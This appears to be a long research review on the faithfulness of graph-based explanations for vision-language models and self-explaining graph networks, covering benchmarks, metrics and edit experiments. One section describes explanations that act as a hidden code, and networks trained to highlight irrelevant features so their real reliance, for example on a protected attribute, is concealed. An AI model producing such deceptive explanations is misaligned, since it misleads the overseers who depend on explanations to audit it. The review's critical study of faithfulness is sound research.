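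For short captions, grouping increased the average gap between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given how widely the results varied. For captions of more than 30 words, grouping gave a better fit after a correction for the number of nodes, but the raw tokens gave a slightly larger gap between the curves. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the raw graph captured the model's scattered responses to adverbs and background noise. If so, the grouped graph is easier for a doctor to read because it leaves out part of what the model does.

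Large inputs lead to other omissions. A caption of 30 tokens and an image of 196 patches form 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP can first select the 72 tokens and patches with the largest individual scores and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. This may exclude a token or patch whose positive and negative interactions cancel. FIxLIP also models interactions only between pairs, so its graph can only approximate a three-way interaction. Baniecki and colleagues found signs of one in a picture of a town clock, between the word "town" and two patches that each contained part of the same word on a sign.

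### The cost for models that generate text

The shortcut that makes FIxLIP practical doesn't work for VLMs that write answers. They process the image and the text together, so every combination of masks needs a new run. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,500 masked runs of Qwen3-VL-8B took 23 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, FIxLIP's two million scores would take about nine hours for a single question.

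Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network to predict the results of the masked runs, which cut the time to 0.13 seconds. However, the network estimates only the contributions of single words and regions, so its graph would have nodes but no edges. Ky and colleagues left out of their benchmark two methods that draw interactions between words and patches, FIxLIP and MultiSHAP, because of the computation they require. So the best-tested graphs of this kind explain models that score how well an image and a text match, not the text-generating models most people use.

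### Agarwal's case for testing both inputs together

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on explanations that treat each type of input separately, because a model's decision can depend on a relation between inputs that these explanations can't represent. For example, a speaker's words may be positive while the tone is sarcastic, and highlighting the positive words then misses what decided the answer. Separate explanations also tend to overstate each input's importance, because they can't show when one input made the other irrelevant.

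Agarwal proposes three requirements. The first is that ΔE ≥ αΔf − β, where Δf is how much the output changes when researchers blank out one input, ΔE is how much the explanation for that input changes, and α and β are constants. This catches an explanation that leaves out an input the model relied on, but not one that includes an input the model ignored. If the model ignored the X-ray, Δf is zero and any heatmap satisfies the inequality, even though he says a reliable explanation should show that the X-ray played no part.

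Another requirement is stability. In one of his examples, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog did not change the model's caption, but the explanation ranked the concept "memes" above "puppy" afterward. The remaining requirement, which he calls synergistic faithfulness, applies the tests of necessity and sufficiency to each type of input in turn.

That last requirement has a problem when the inputs are redundant. Ky and colleagues consider a model that can answer with full confidence from either the image or the text. Even if an explanation marks exactly the right patches, deleting them changes nothing because the text is still there, so the explanation gets the worst possible deletion score. In the insertion test, the model is already fully confident before any patches are restored, so every explanation gets a perfect score, including a random one.

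Ky and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and a human-drawn box around the racket. The deletion curve stays nearly flat. They treat the box as a perfect explanation, but a person drew it, and the model may have answered from the question's wording. In that case, the flat curve correctly shows that the box doesn't explain the answer. Deleting image patches can't show whether the model had good evidence in both the image and the wording or never used the image.

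Models often depend heavily on the text. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) analysed 20 VLMs on six benchmarks. On three of them, including the university-level test MMMU, information from the text alone made up more than 60% of the total. On the other three, synergy had a larger share than text alone. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine VLMs on pictures that contradict common sense. They scored each answer by how strongly the inputs pulled it towards what the model would say without the picture. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, which sets common sense against the picture. On two ordinary benchmarks, the same score identified one model's errors only modestly better than chance. Still, for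 many questions an accurate graph would have no edge between the words and the image.

### Scoring explanations by their interaction

Ky and colleagues compared eight explanation methods and a random ranking on three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using three question-answering benchmarks designed to limit guessing from the text. Each method ranked the image patches and the words, and the researchers scored the two rankings separately with insertion and deletion. If the scores measured a method's general quality, methods that did well on images should also have done well on text. The correlation between the methods' order on images and their order on text was −0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It was 0.50 on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions depend more strictly on the picture, but with only eight methods and the random ranking to compare, that could be chance.

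Their detailed results suggest that noise explains some of the disagreement. On Qwen2.5-VL, every method's average image score was within 0.01 of zero on all three benchmarks, so the methods' ranking there means very little. This supports the complaint that image deletion fails to separate good methods from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence that the image and text tests favour different methods.

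Their alternative, also called synergistic faithfulness, applies the four-run difference to the highest-ranked patches and words. For a given share k, such as the top 20% of each, they compute

deletion(k) = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(intact)

insertion(k) = f(both shown) − f(patches shown) − f(words shown) + f(nothing shown)

They average each over values of k from 0 to 1, then average the two results. If the model needs both the racket and the word "racket", a ranking that puts them first scores close to 1.

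In a validation test on 200 examples, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with an exact Shapley interaction index. The score took 11 seconds per example to compute, and the exact index took 281. But the exact index used a much simplified input with eight parts: the top patches, the top words, and six groups that mixed the remaining patches and words. It measured the interaction between the top patches as one block and the top words as another, with no separate value for any one word and patch. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the exact index is an average that already includes the deletion and insertion formulas. The deletion formula is the interaction with all six groups visible, the insertion formula is the interaction with all six hidden, and together they carry two-sevenths of the index's weight.

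The score is also worse for a correct explanation than for a wrong one in the redundant case that motivated it. Suppose confidence is 1 if the model has either the racket or the telling words, and 0 if it has neither. With a correct ranking, deletion gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 and insertion gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A ranking that puts the racket and the telling words last scores higher, because it gets zero at nearly every step. The measure makes sense for questions that need both inputs, so the choice of benchmarks matters a lot.

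### Small differences between methods

The table shows the results for some of the methods. The last column is an estimate of each method's advantage over a random ranking after adjusting for the model, benchmark and question.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0 |
| LLaVA-CAM (designed for VLMs) | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
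| TAM (designed for VLMs) | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| GradCAM | 0.084 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 | 0.029 |

The two methods designed for VLMs barely beat random rankings. AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network, did best. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, was a close second. Ky and colleagues think the VLM methods pick out conspicuous things. When the question was how many scarves a picture contained, both VLM methods concentrated on a bright red mat and a person's torso.

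All the differences are small. Even AttnLRP's advantage of 0.029 is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of its scores. The benchmarks contain enough questions to make such an advantage statistically clear, but we can infer little from it about any single explanation. Part of the score is the same for every method, because at k = 1 the selection includes all the patches and words, whatever their order. The choice of model affected the scores more than the choice of method. On MMStar, random rankings averaged 0.172 on the InternVL model, more than twice the best method's 0.079 on Qwen2.5-VL.

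More importantly for graphs, the study scored only the ranked patches and words, not the edges linking them. Suppose one explanation links "cat" to the cat in the image and "dog" to the dog, and another swaps the links. If both rank the patches and words the same way, they get the same score. A high score would show that the selected words and patches interact as groups, but it wouldn't test the individual links.

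### Other ways to judge the inputs together

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, rank image patches and words together and delete from both. They found that existing methods tend to rank words too high. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods had no image patches in their top ten items, many of which were answer letters and punctuation. On MMStar, attention rollout came seventh of eight methods in the joint deletion test, although it had been almost the best in Ky and colleagues' benchmark. The two tests used different models and competing methods. They also measured different quantities, since joint deletion counts the whole fall in confidence, whether or not it came from an interaction.

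Yuan and colleagues use Shapley values to divide credit between images and text and put them on a common scale. In the first row of the table of four cases, where the inputs are stronger together, the image gets 0.3 and the text gets 0.4. In the redundant case, each gets 0.35. These shares are similar even though the interactions are 0.4 and −0.7, so dividing credit fairly doesn't show whether the model combined the image and text.

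In *LEMON*, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) accept Agarwal's complaint about separate explanations but address it with less computation. They fit one formula to all the inputs at once, with a contribution for each patch and word and a total for each type of input. This method needs 35 to 67 times fewer model runs than strong competing methods and gets comparable deletion scores. But the formula only adds contributions, so it has no term for interactions. It could show that the X-ray contributed nothing, but not that the X-ray mattered only because of something in the notes.

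Agarwal also called for artificial tasks in which researchers know in advance how much each input contributes. Belsare and colleagues have since built one and used it to test methods including MultiSHAP, whose edges join individual words to individual image patches.

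## Does a model built around a scene graph answer from that graph?

The strongest case for graph explanations is a model that answers from a scene graph, because a researcher can delete any edge from its input. Even so, the graph may not explain the answer, since the model also receives the question and may use very little of the graph.

### Walking to the answer

*Graphhopper* shows how such a system works. One network detects the objects in the picture and another predicts their attributes and relations, producing a set of triples such as (motorcycle, has part, tire). Colours and sizes are nodes too, so a white number on a shirt becomes a "number" node joined to a "white" node. The system then adds a hub node connected to every other node and, for yes-or-no questions, a YES node and a NO node.

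An agent starts at the hub. At each step, a network combines the question with the path so far and assigns a probability to every edge that leaves the current node. The agent takes up to four steps, and its final node is the answer. For yes-or-no questions, it returns to the hub after four steps and takes four more. When asked to name the appliance that is not small, it went from the hub to "large" and then to "refrigerator". During training, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing on the right node and 0 otherwise, so it gets no extra reward for taking a sensible route.

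Graphhopper correctly answered 92.3% of questions on GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, when it used scene graphs prepared by people. Humans scored 89.3%. Graphhopper's accuracy fell to 81.4% when software predicted the relations and to 56.7% when software also predicted the objects and attributes, so most of the loss came from misidentified objects and attributes.

A graph with such errors can still explain the model's answer. If the software labels a horse as a dog and the model answers "dog", the wrong label explains the mistake. A right answer that the graph doesn't support is more suspicious. To answer an open question, the agent has to finish on the answer's node, so it fails if the software missed that node. For yes-or-no questions, the YES and NO nodes are always available. On fully generated graphs, Graphhopper got 69.5% of yes-or-no questions right but only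 44.7% of open ones, although it had scored about 92% on both with the human-made graphs. Guessing would get roughly half of the yes-or-no questions right, so some of those correct answers probably depended little on the graph.

### What a node's label leaves out

Another of Graphhopper's questions was whether the pepper and the vegetable to the right of the ice cube were both green. The agent went from the hub to "green" and "pepper", returned to the hub, then went to "green", "vegetable" and YES. The path never visits the ice cube or follows a "right of" edge, though it otherwise looks like a good explanation. The agent may have ignored that part of the question and would have accepted any green vegetable, or the "vegetable" node may already have contained its position relative to the ice cube.

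The second possibility arises because a graph network processes the nodes before the agent starts walking. Each node begins as a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its label. The network then mixes in the vectors of its neighbours, roughly as

new vector of node i = Σ aᵢⱼ W (old vector of node j)

where j runs over the nodes connected to i, aᵢⱼ is an attention weight and W is a learned matrix. Graphhopper does this twice, so the vector for "vegetable" can include information about the ice cube and about objects one edge beyond it. The diagram still just labels the node "vegetable".

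The mixing is meant to let the agent tell apart two nodes with the same label. The Graphhopper paper suggests that it is also why accuracy holds up on questions that need many reasoning steps. If so, some of the reasoning happens before the walk begins, and the path can't show it. One could test this by deleting the edge between the vegetable and the ice cube before the mixing, while keeping every edge on the agent's path. If answers to questions like this one often changed, that would show that the model used such relations even though the path omitted them.

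### Edges from another model's heatmaps

TaRGo, a 2026 system, builds path-finding into a VLM. In *Learning to Walk the Right Paths*, Li, Jia and Zheng add three graph layers to a VLM called ALBEF. The nodes are image regions and words. A small network scores possible paths through them and keeps the best five, each with a length of at most six. One of these paths is "man–kneeling–weightlifting".

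TaRGo's edges come from several sources. It connects image regions that have similar vectors, and it connects words that are grammatically related. On GQA, it also uses relations annotated by people. Some other datasets lack these annotations, so the researchers create extra edges for them from the heatmaps of a pre-trained ALBEF model. TaRGo does take these edges as input, but they reflect which regions influenced ALBEF. A reader could easily mistake one for a relation in the picture or for something TaRGo inferred.

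The graph does seem to help, since replacing the graph layers with ordinary attention lowered accuracy on GQA by 2.5%. But randomly removing 90% of the edges lowered accuracy only from 62.8% to 60.7%. Li and colleagues present this as robustness, which is fair for a system that has to cope with noisy graphs. It is less reassuring for someone reading the five highlighted paths, because most individual edges evidently made little difference to most answers. The remaining edges may have compensated for the missing ones. Information can also travel through the ordinary attention modules before and after the graph layers, where it doesn't have to follow the graph's edges.

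To assess interpretability, Li and colleagues measured how well TaRGo's heatmaps overlapped with the correct object boxes, and TaRGo scored 4.5% higher than ALBEF. This doesn't show whether the answer depended on the highlighted paths. A more direct test would delete the five highlighted paths and compare the effect on the model's answers with that of deleting five random paths of the same length.

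### Keeping only the relevant objects

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, developed a test of whether models rely on the right objects. The model answers each GQA question with all the detected objects, then with only those that are relevant according to GQA's annotations, and then with only the irrelevant ones. A question passes if the model keeps its original answer, right or wrong, with only the relevant objects and changes it with only the irrelevant ones. Both conditions must hold for the same question because a model that ignores the picture would always satisfy the first.

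The table shows percentage results for five of the models. Most were designed to take a list of detected objects instead of a full scene graph, and all predate today's VLMs.

| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Questions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn (attention over objects) | 58.0 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| OSCAR+ (large pre-trained transformer) | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 |
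| DFOL (partly symbolic) | 57.5 | 57.4 | 36.7 | 30.2 |
| UpDn with VisFIS training | 60.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 32.6 |
| VLR (symbolic) | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate model, but it still answered half the questions correctly with every relevant object removed, and only about 30% of its correct answers passed the test. VLR, which reasons in explicit symbolic steps, passed most often but was the least accurate of the five. Giving UpDn the same object detector as OSCAR+ raised its pass rate from 25% to 33%, so OSCAR+'s extensive pre-training had not made it rely more on the right objects.

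However, a model can fail this test even if it used the right object. If the question is "Is the car red?" and the car is blue, the right answer is "no", which is still reasonable after the car is removed. Asked what colour the grass is, a model might use the grass in the image, but still answer "green" from the word "grass" in the question once the grass is removed. Reich and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotations can be incomplete. If they mark only one player as relevant to a question about a football shirt, teammates in the same shirt count as "irrelevant", and the model can still answer from them after that player is removed. The pass rates therefore probably understate how often the models used the relevant objects.

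Passing the test is evidence that the model uses the objects in the graph, but not that it uses the relations between them. A model could pass even if it answered "Is the car left of the tree?" by checking only that both were present.

Reich and colleagues also used a version of GQA designed to stop models from relying on the usual answers to each kind of question. UpDn's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary test questions to 31% on this version, while VLR's stayed at about 56%. This is better evidence that VLR was answering from the picture. Training UpDn with VisFIS, a method meant to make models rely on the right objects, improved its pass rate, but its accuracy still fell from 53% to 33%.

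### Networks that choose their own explanation

A model can also select part of the scene graph and answer from that part alone. Tilli and Vu (2024), in *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, built a system that scores each node against the question, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring nodes and hides the rest. With GQA's human-made graphs, answering from a small subgraph did not lower the system's accuracy. The best version averaged 93.3%, compared with 92.1% for the same system without selection.

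Tilli and Vu then checked how often words from the question and the answer appeared in the chosen subgraph, and asked 60 people to compare subgraphs from three selection methods. People's ranking matched the ranking by word overlap, although with only three methods, two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Both measures assess whether the subgraph is a plausible explanation, not whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

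Researchers call GNNs of this type self-explaining. A selector reads the whole graph and chooses a subgraph, which serves as the explanation, and a classifier answers from that subgraph alone. This design doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, because the selector is also part of the model, and its choice can depend on parts of the graph that it leaves out.

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* compared the explanations from four such networks with random subgraphs of the same size, across 14 combinations of network and dataset. The explanations did better than the random subgraphs in 11 combinations on Fid−, which tests sufficiency. They did better in only seven on Fid+, which tests necessity, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. One network classified a set of artificial graphs perfectly, yet deleting its explanation changed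 almost none of its results, while deleting a random subgraph changed half of them. The paper suggests that some of these networks reason by comparing the input with learned examples, and that the explanation loses accuracy when the networks translate this comparison back into nodes and edges.

### Trivial explanations

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) analyzes several popular self-explaining GNNs, which are trained to give correct answers and select small subgraphs. If the network is always right and its selector either fully keeps or fully drops each edge, the explanation that best meets these goals is the smallest subgraph that still gives the same answer, which the paper calls a trivial explanation.

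Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph has any edges, and the graph is a triangle. One edge is enough for the answer "yes", so any single edge is a trivial explanation. Removing that edge leaves two others, which means the answer stays the same and the explanation's necessity is zero. The paper combines sufficiency S and necessity N into one faithfulness score using their harmonic mean:

faithfulness = 2SN / (S + N)

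With S = 1 and N = 0, the score is zero, even though the network is always right.

The chosen edge is enough for the answer, and the score is zero only because the other edges can replace it, so this result is less serious than it sounds. A more worrying result in the same paper is that two networks can do different tasks and still give the same explanations. In its example, one network checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has one. Whenever both answer "yes", any single edge is a trivial explanation for either.

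The equivalent for a scene graph would be the questions "Is anyone holding something?" and "Is everyone holding something?" If both answers are "yes", the subgraph "woman, holding, umbrella" is enough on its own to give either answer. It would be a good explanation for the first, but it leaves out the most important evidence for the second, which is that nobody else is empty-handed.

Azzolin and colleagues proved that trivial explanations work well when the answer depends only on whether some pattern is present. In that case, adding the rest of the graph back can't change the answer. For other tasks, they suggest adding a second, readable part to the network to handle facts about individual nodes, such as how many have each colour, which leaves the GNN to handle patterns of edges. In their experiments, the combined network recovered short rules and performed as well as or better than ordinary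 self-explaining GNNs. But the added part doesn't help with a property like "everyone is holding something", which depends on edges across the whole graph.

### Explanations that work as a code

A trivial explanation is at least evidence for the answer, but Azzolin and colleagues showed in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that an explanation can contain no evidence. In their example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer.

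The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red and only the green node otherwise. The classifier learns that violet means "yes" and green means "no". The network is always right, but its single-node explanation never includes the red and blue nodes that determined the answer. Green and violet are an arbitrary code between the two parts of the network, which would work equally well if they were swapped. The paper proves that for five designs of self-explaining GNN, a solution like this can be optimal under the training objective, including the part that rewards small explanations.

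The researchers first trained networks to highlight punctuation in film reviews and background pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Someone could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

Ordinary training can also produce these codes, although it often doesn't. One normally trained network recognised digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting the background. But another design highlighted the digits themselves, and some networks picked out emotional words in the reviews.

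A scene-graph system could in principle signal its answer through an arbitrary choice of nodes, such as "sky" for yes and "ground" for no. Tilli and Vu's results make such a code unlikely for most open questions, because words from the answer appeared in the best version's subgraphs about 93% of the time. But a subgraph can contain the right answer without any of the reasoning behind it. For example, if the question asks for the colour of the car to the left of the tree, a selector could compare the positions, find the car and pass on only the node "red".

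### How far the repairs work

Azzolin and colleagues propose a test that keeps the explanation and adds back many different parts of the original graph. If the explanation is sufficient, none of these additions should change the answer. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, and the network answers "no" because there are more red nodes than blue, but gives the green node as its explanation. If the test adds back the violet node, all three blue nodes and only one red node, the selector receives more blue nodes than red and the answer changes to "yes", so the explanation fails the test.

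With 50 attempts per graph, this test rejected 94–100% of the deliberately false explanations for digits and molecules, but 48–62% of those for the coloured graphs and film reviews. It can also reject a correct explanation if a partial graph is strange enough to make the network's output unreliable. The test doesn't penalise explanations that include too much. One network returned the entire graph as its explanation for every film review, and the test rejected none of these explanations.

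Other repairs try to make the explanations more stable. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that networks trained from different random starting points gave different explanations. They attributed this to too many unnecessary edges in the explanations, and proposed combining several networks. Using five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one. Pushing harder for small explanations also has risks. In one experiment in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, a very strong push cut accuracy from above 95% to 81% and made even the important edges' scores less stable.

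That paper studies what happens when a network receives its own explanation as input. If the explanation contains the evidence the network used, the network should select the same edges again, but it often drops some and adds others. The cause is the same mixing between neighbours that hid information in Graphhopper's nodes. Weakening some edges changes the vectors of nearby nodes, which changes the scores of other edges. The edges people had marked as important mostly kept their scores.

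The proposed repair lowers the scores of unstable edges:

new score = max(0, (1 − ηd) × old score)

Here d is the difference between an edge's scores in the two runs, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 in the first run and 0.3 in the second ends up with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An edge that scores 0.7 in both runs stays at 0.7 and now ranks above the first edge.

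This brought the explanations closer to the human annotations in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computation. The effect on faithfulness was less consistent. For one type of network, Fid− improved from 2.06% to 1.24% on one set of molecules but worsened from 0.37% to 1.22% on another. The paper suggests that the changed scores made the inputs less like those the network was trained on.

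In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai and colleagues (2026) go further and fine-tune networks to reproduce their own explanations. They report better explanations on several measures. But a network can reproduce a false explanation. If the network that counts red and blue nodes receives only the green node, it counts zero of each, treats this as a tie and selects the green node again.

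## Does a model use the graph it writes out before answering?

A VLM with no graph layers can still write a scene graph as text before answering. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) uses two prompts. The first includes an image, a question and an instruction to list the relevant objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. The second includes the model's list and an instruction to answer using "the image and scene graph as context". Because the model still has the image, it can answer without using the graph.

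Someone who presents such a graph as an explanation may be claiming that it describes the picture correctly, that writing it makes the model more accurate, or that the model derived its answer from it. Only the last claim concerns faithfulness, and the other two can be true even if it is false. For example, a model could write a perfect graph and then answer from the wording of the question instead.

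Researchers don't always distinguish between these claims. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" to mean that the written steps match the image, and points out that many evaluations assume the answer follows from those steps. *SceneAlign* (2026) alters scene graphs, for example by swapping or replacing parts, and uses the resulting bad reasoning as negative examples in training. This may teach a model to describe scenes more accurately, but the model could still reach its answers without relying on those descriptions.

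### Causal graphs and the ViLCaR benchmark

*Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs* uses graphs that contain only what is relevant to the question. For "Have these people just married?", the graph includes a wedding dress, a suit, a cake, and the assumption, not visible in the image, that a decorated cake is a sign of a wedding. A VLM drafted each graph, and other vision models checked it against the image. A language model that couldn't see the image then removed whatever it didn't need to reach the right answer.

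The benchmark built from these graphs, ViLCaR, has about 12,500 items and scores models in three ways. Causal attribution measures how much of the graph appears in the model's written reasoning. Since the model may use different words, the researchers compare phrases with the formula

S = S_BERT × S_W2V × (1 + P)

where S_BERT and S_W2V are two measures of similarity in meaning and P is the overlap in words. A triplet such as (cake, typical, wedding) counts as found if at least half of its elements score above a threshold. For causal inference, another language model judges how well the reasoning agrees with the graph's assumptions. The remaining score is the accuracy of the answers.

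| Prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Causal attribution | Causal inference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question only | 0.458 | 0.652 | 0.763 |
| With example questions and answers | 0.455 | 0.654 | 0.763 |
| With causal graphs | 0.488 | 0.690 | 0.768 |

The researchers conclude that VLMs mostly lack guidance about what is relevant, not the ability to reason. The evidence is fairly weak. They tested one model, and the bottom row is the best of several configurations. Both graph scores are higher when the reasoning resembles the reference graphs, so showing similar graphs to the model could raise them without changing how it reaches its answers. The causal inference judge also seems lenient. In one example, the model wrongly concluded that the question couldn't be answered, and its reasoning still scored 0.64, close to the average. Accuracy, the only score that doesn't depend on the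 graphs, rose by 0.005, which is about six questions if the test set is a tenth of the benchmark.

### Supplied graphs and self-written graphs

Even a large gain from supplied graphs wouldn't show that a model uses the graphs it writes itself, because a supplied graph can contain information that the model failed to get from the image. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026) gave ten VLMs scene graphs of charts, which raised their accuracy by an average of 8.9 points over a prompt without them. Gemma 4-12B improved from 40.2% to 67.4%. But the graphs included text and numbers from the charts, so the models had less to read from the images. In a test on one model, removing the relationships from the graphs lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model used the relationships it was given.

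A graph that the model writes itself contains only what the model has already extracted from the image or guessed. If writing the graph improves the model's answers, the improvement must come from setting out the information, from the extra steps, or from what the model learned while training to write graphs.

*Scene Graph Thinking* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called SaGe, based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to name the relevant objects, with coordinates and an estimated depth for each, before answering. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the original model scored 75.4%. Training on the answers alone raised this to 79.1%, and training on the written objects as well raised it to 83.2%. Naming the objects without coordinates or depth gave only 79.9%, so most of the extra gain came from the coordinates and depth.

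Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 89.0%, using rewards for right answers, correct formatting, objects relevant to the question, and descriptions that matched the marked regions. None of these rewards depends on whether the answer follows from the objects. Yang and colleagues also chose not to reward particular edges, because several relations can correctly link the same two objects. These results are good evidence that the training works, but it may have worked by improving the model's perception. In that case, SaGe might do nearly as well if it answered without writing anything first.

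### The missing badge

*Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called G2 that writes a scene graph, then uses the graph, the image and the question to produce an answer and a reason. In one example, G2 is asked the occupation of a person in a still from a film. Its graph lists a tie, a book, a chair and "person in uniform". G2 answers that she is a police officer "because she is wearing a badge on her uniform", but the graph contains no badge.

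The paper treats this as a strength, since the graph and the model's view of the scene complement each other. This may improve accuracy, but it means the graph can't be the whole explanation. A uniform could equally belong to a pilot or a security guard. G2 writes the reason after the answer, so the reason could not have produced the answer. G2 may have detected the badge in the image, or it may have arrived at "police officer" for some other reason and then added a badge because police officers usually wear one.

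Changing "person in uniform" to "person in apron" in the graph, without changing the image, would show whether the graph contributed to G2's answer. If G2 still answered "police officer", it probably didn't need that edge. Annotators fully accepted 63.1% of G2's explanations in a sample where its answers were correct, but their ratings measure only plausibility.

### Editing the graph and keeping the image

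The same kind of edit can test any written graph. In one of SaGe's examples, the question is whether a jar is left or right of a pitcher. SaGe writes that the jar spans horizontal positions 564 to 671 and the pitcher 770 to 908, and concludes that the jar is on the left. A researcher could change the jar's position to 930 to 990, delete the conclusion, and let the model continue from there with the original image.

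| Text returned to the model | Answer if it uses the text | Answer if it uses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Left | Left |
| Same positions, reworded | Left | Left |
| Jar's depth changed | Left | Left |
| Jar's position changed to 930–990 | Right | Left |

Only the last row distinguishes the two routes. The rewording and the change of depth are controls, because a model that changes its answer after any edit may just be reacting to unfamiliar text. The new answer also has to be the one the edit implies. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show this, since the edit could have confused the model.

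Neither result is conclusive. A model that sticks with "left" may have detected that the new position contradicts the image, in which case relying on the image would be sensible. If a model switches to "right", the text can control its answer, but the model might also have used the image on the original run. Some models may follow any text in the prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrites its own explanation to support a different answer. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model then gives that answer, so a model that follows any text it is given would always pass.

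The closest large experiment used text without images. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on tasks where a written structure determines the answer, such as a grading checklist whose items add up to a mark. They measured how often a model's answer matched the structure it had written. On three of the four tasks, this rate was about 20 percentage points lower when they also required the answer to match after they edited the structure.

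The results depended on whether the model had another way to reach the answer. In one task, models listed the values of variables as a short program ran, then gave its output. The output from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its list 74% of the time, but only 17% after the researchers changed a value in the list. The model could still work out the output from the program. When it graded chemistry answers using a checklist, its marks matched the checklist 83% of the time both before and after edits, perhaps because adding up the checklist was the only easy way to get the mark. A VLM that writes a scene graph usually has another way to reach the answer too, because it can still see the image.

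Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which seems to count against the idea that they were sensibly rejecting false information. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrections applied only to cases where the model's structure had been wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

Firmer instructions helped only a little, while training the models to follow edited structures helped substantially. The gap largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the answer from the structure, so some of the failures had been mistakes in calculation. A tool that receives only the structure also makes the answer depend on that structure by design, as does a system that computes over a scene graph.

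### Swapping whole scene graphs

For scene graphs, the closest evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the whole graph. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a VLM write graphs of what a simulated robot saw as it moved through a house. A version of the same VLM then answered questions using the graphs and a blank image. Replacing the correct graph with one from another episode lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 63.3%, about the level of a model trained without graphs. This model therefore used the graphs' contents.

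In a second experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about real videos and could see frames from them.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Frames only | 47.3 |
| Frames and the correct scene's graph | 44.0 |
| Frames and another scene's graph | 43.8 |
| Graph only | 28.6 |

On average, the model scored no better with the correct graph than with an irrelevant one, and worse with either than with no graph. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the added text may have distracted the model, conflicted with the frames, or gone unused. The model may still have used the graphs for questions about the order in which things appeared, since they listed when each object first appeared. On those questions, it scored 53.8 with the correct graph and 46.2 with the irrelevant one.

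The two experiments are only weak evidence that models read graphs only when they can't see the picture, because the experiments also differed in the answering model, its training and the questions. In the video test, one model wrote the graphs and another read them.

They also provide little evidence about edges. In the simulated houses, correcting the relations between objects lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but none of the questions asked about those relations. A fair test of an edge such as "left of" needs a question whose answer depends on that relation.

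### Edits to visual reasoning in prose

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two VLMs that zoom in on parts of the image as they write out their reasoning. The researchers either inserted mistakes into the text or replaced the zoomed-in pictures with crops from the wrong place.

| Model | Change in V* accuracy after text edits | Change after wrong crops |
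|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 points | −1.1 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.8 points | −3.7 points |

The text clearly affected the answers. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner did almost as well with the wrong crops, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, even though a reader would naturally take the enlarged region as the evidence. However, the models still had the full image. Liu and colleagues trained their own model to choose small crops that were enough to answer the question, which increased the effect of both kinds of edit. In a written graph with boxes, the object names might likewise influence the answer while the boxes have no effect.

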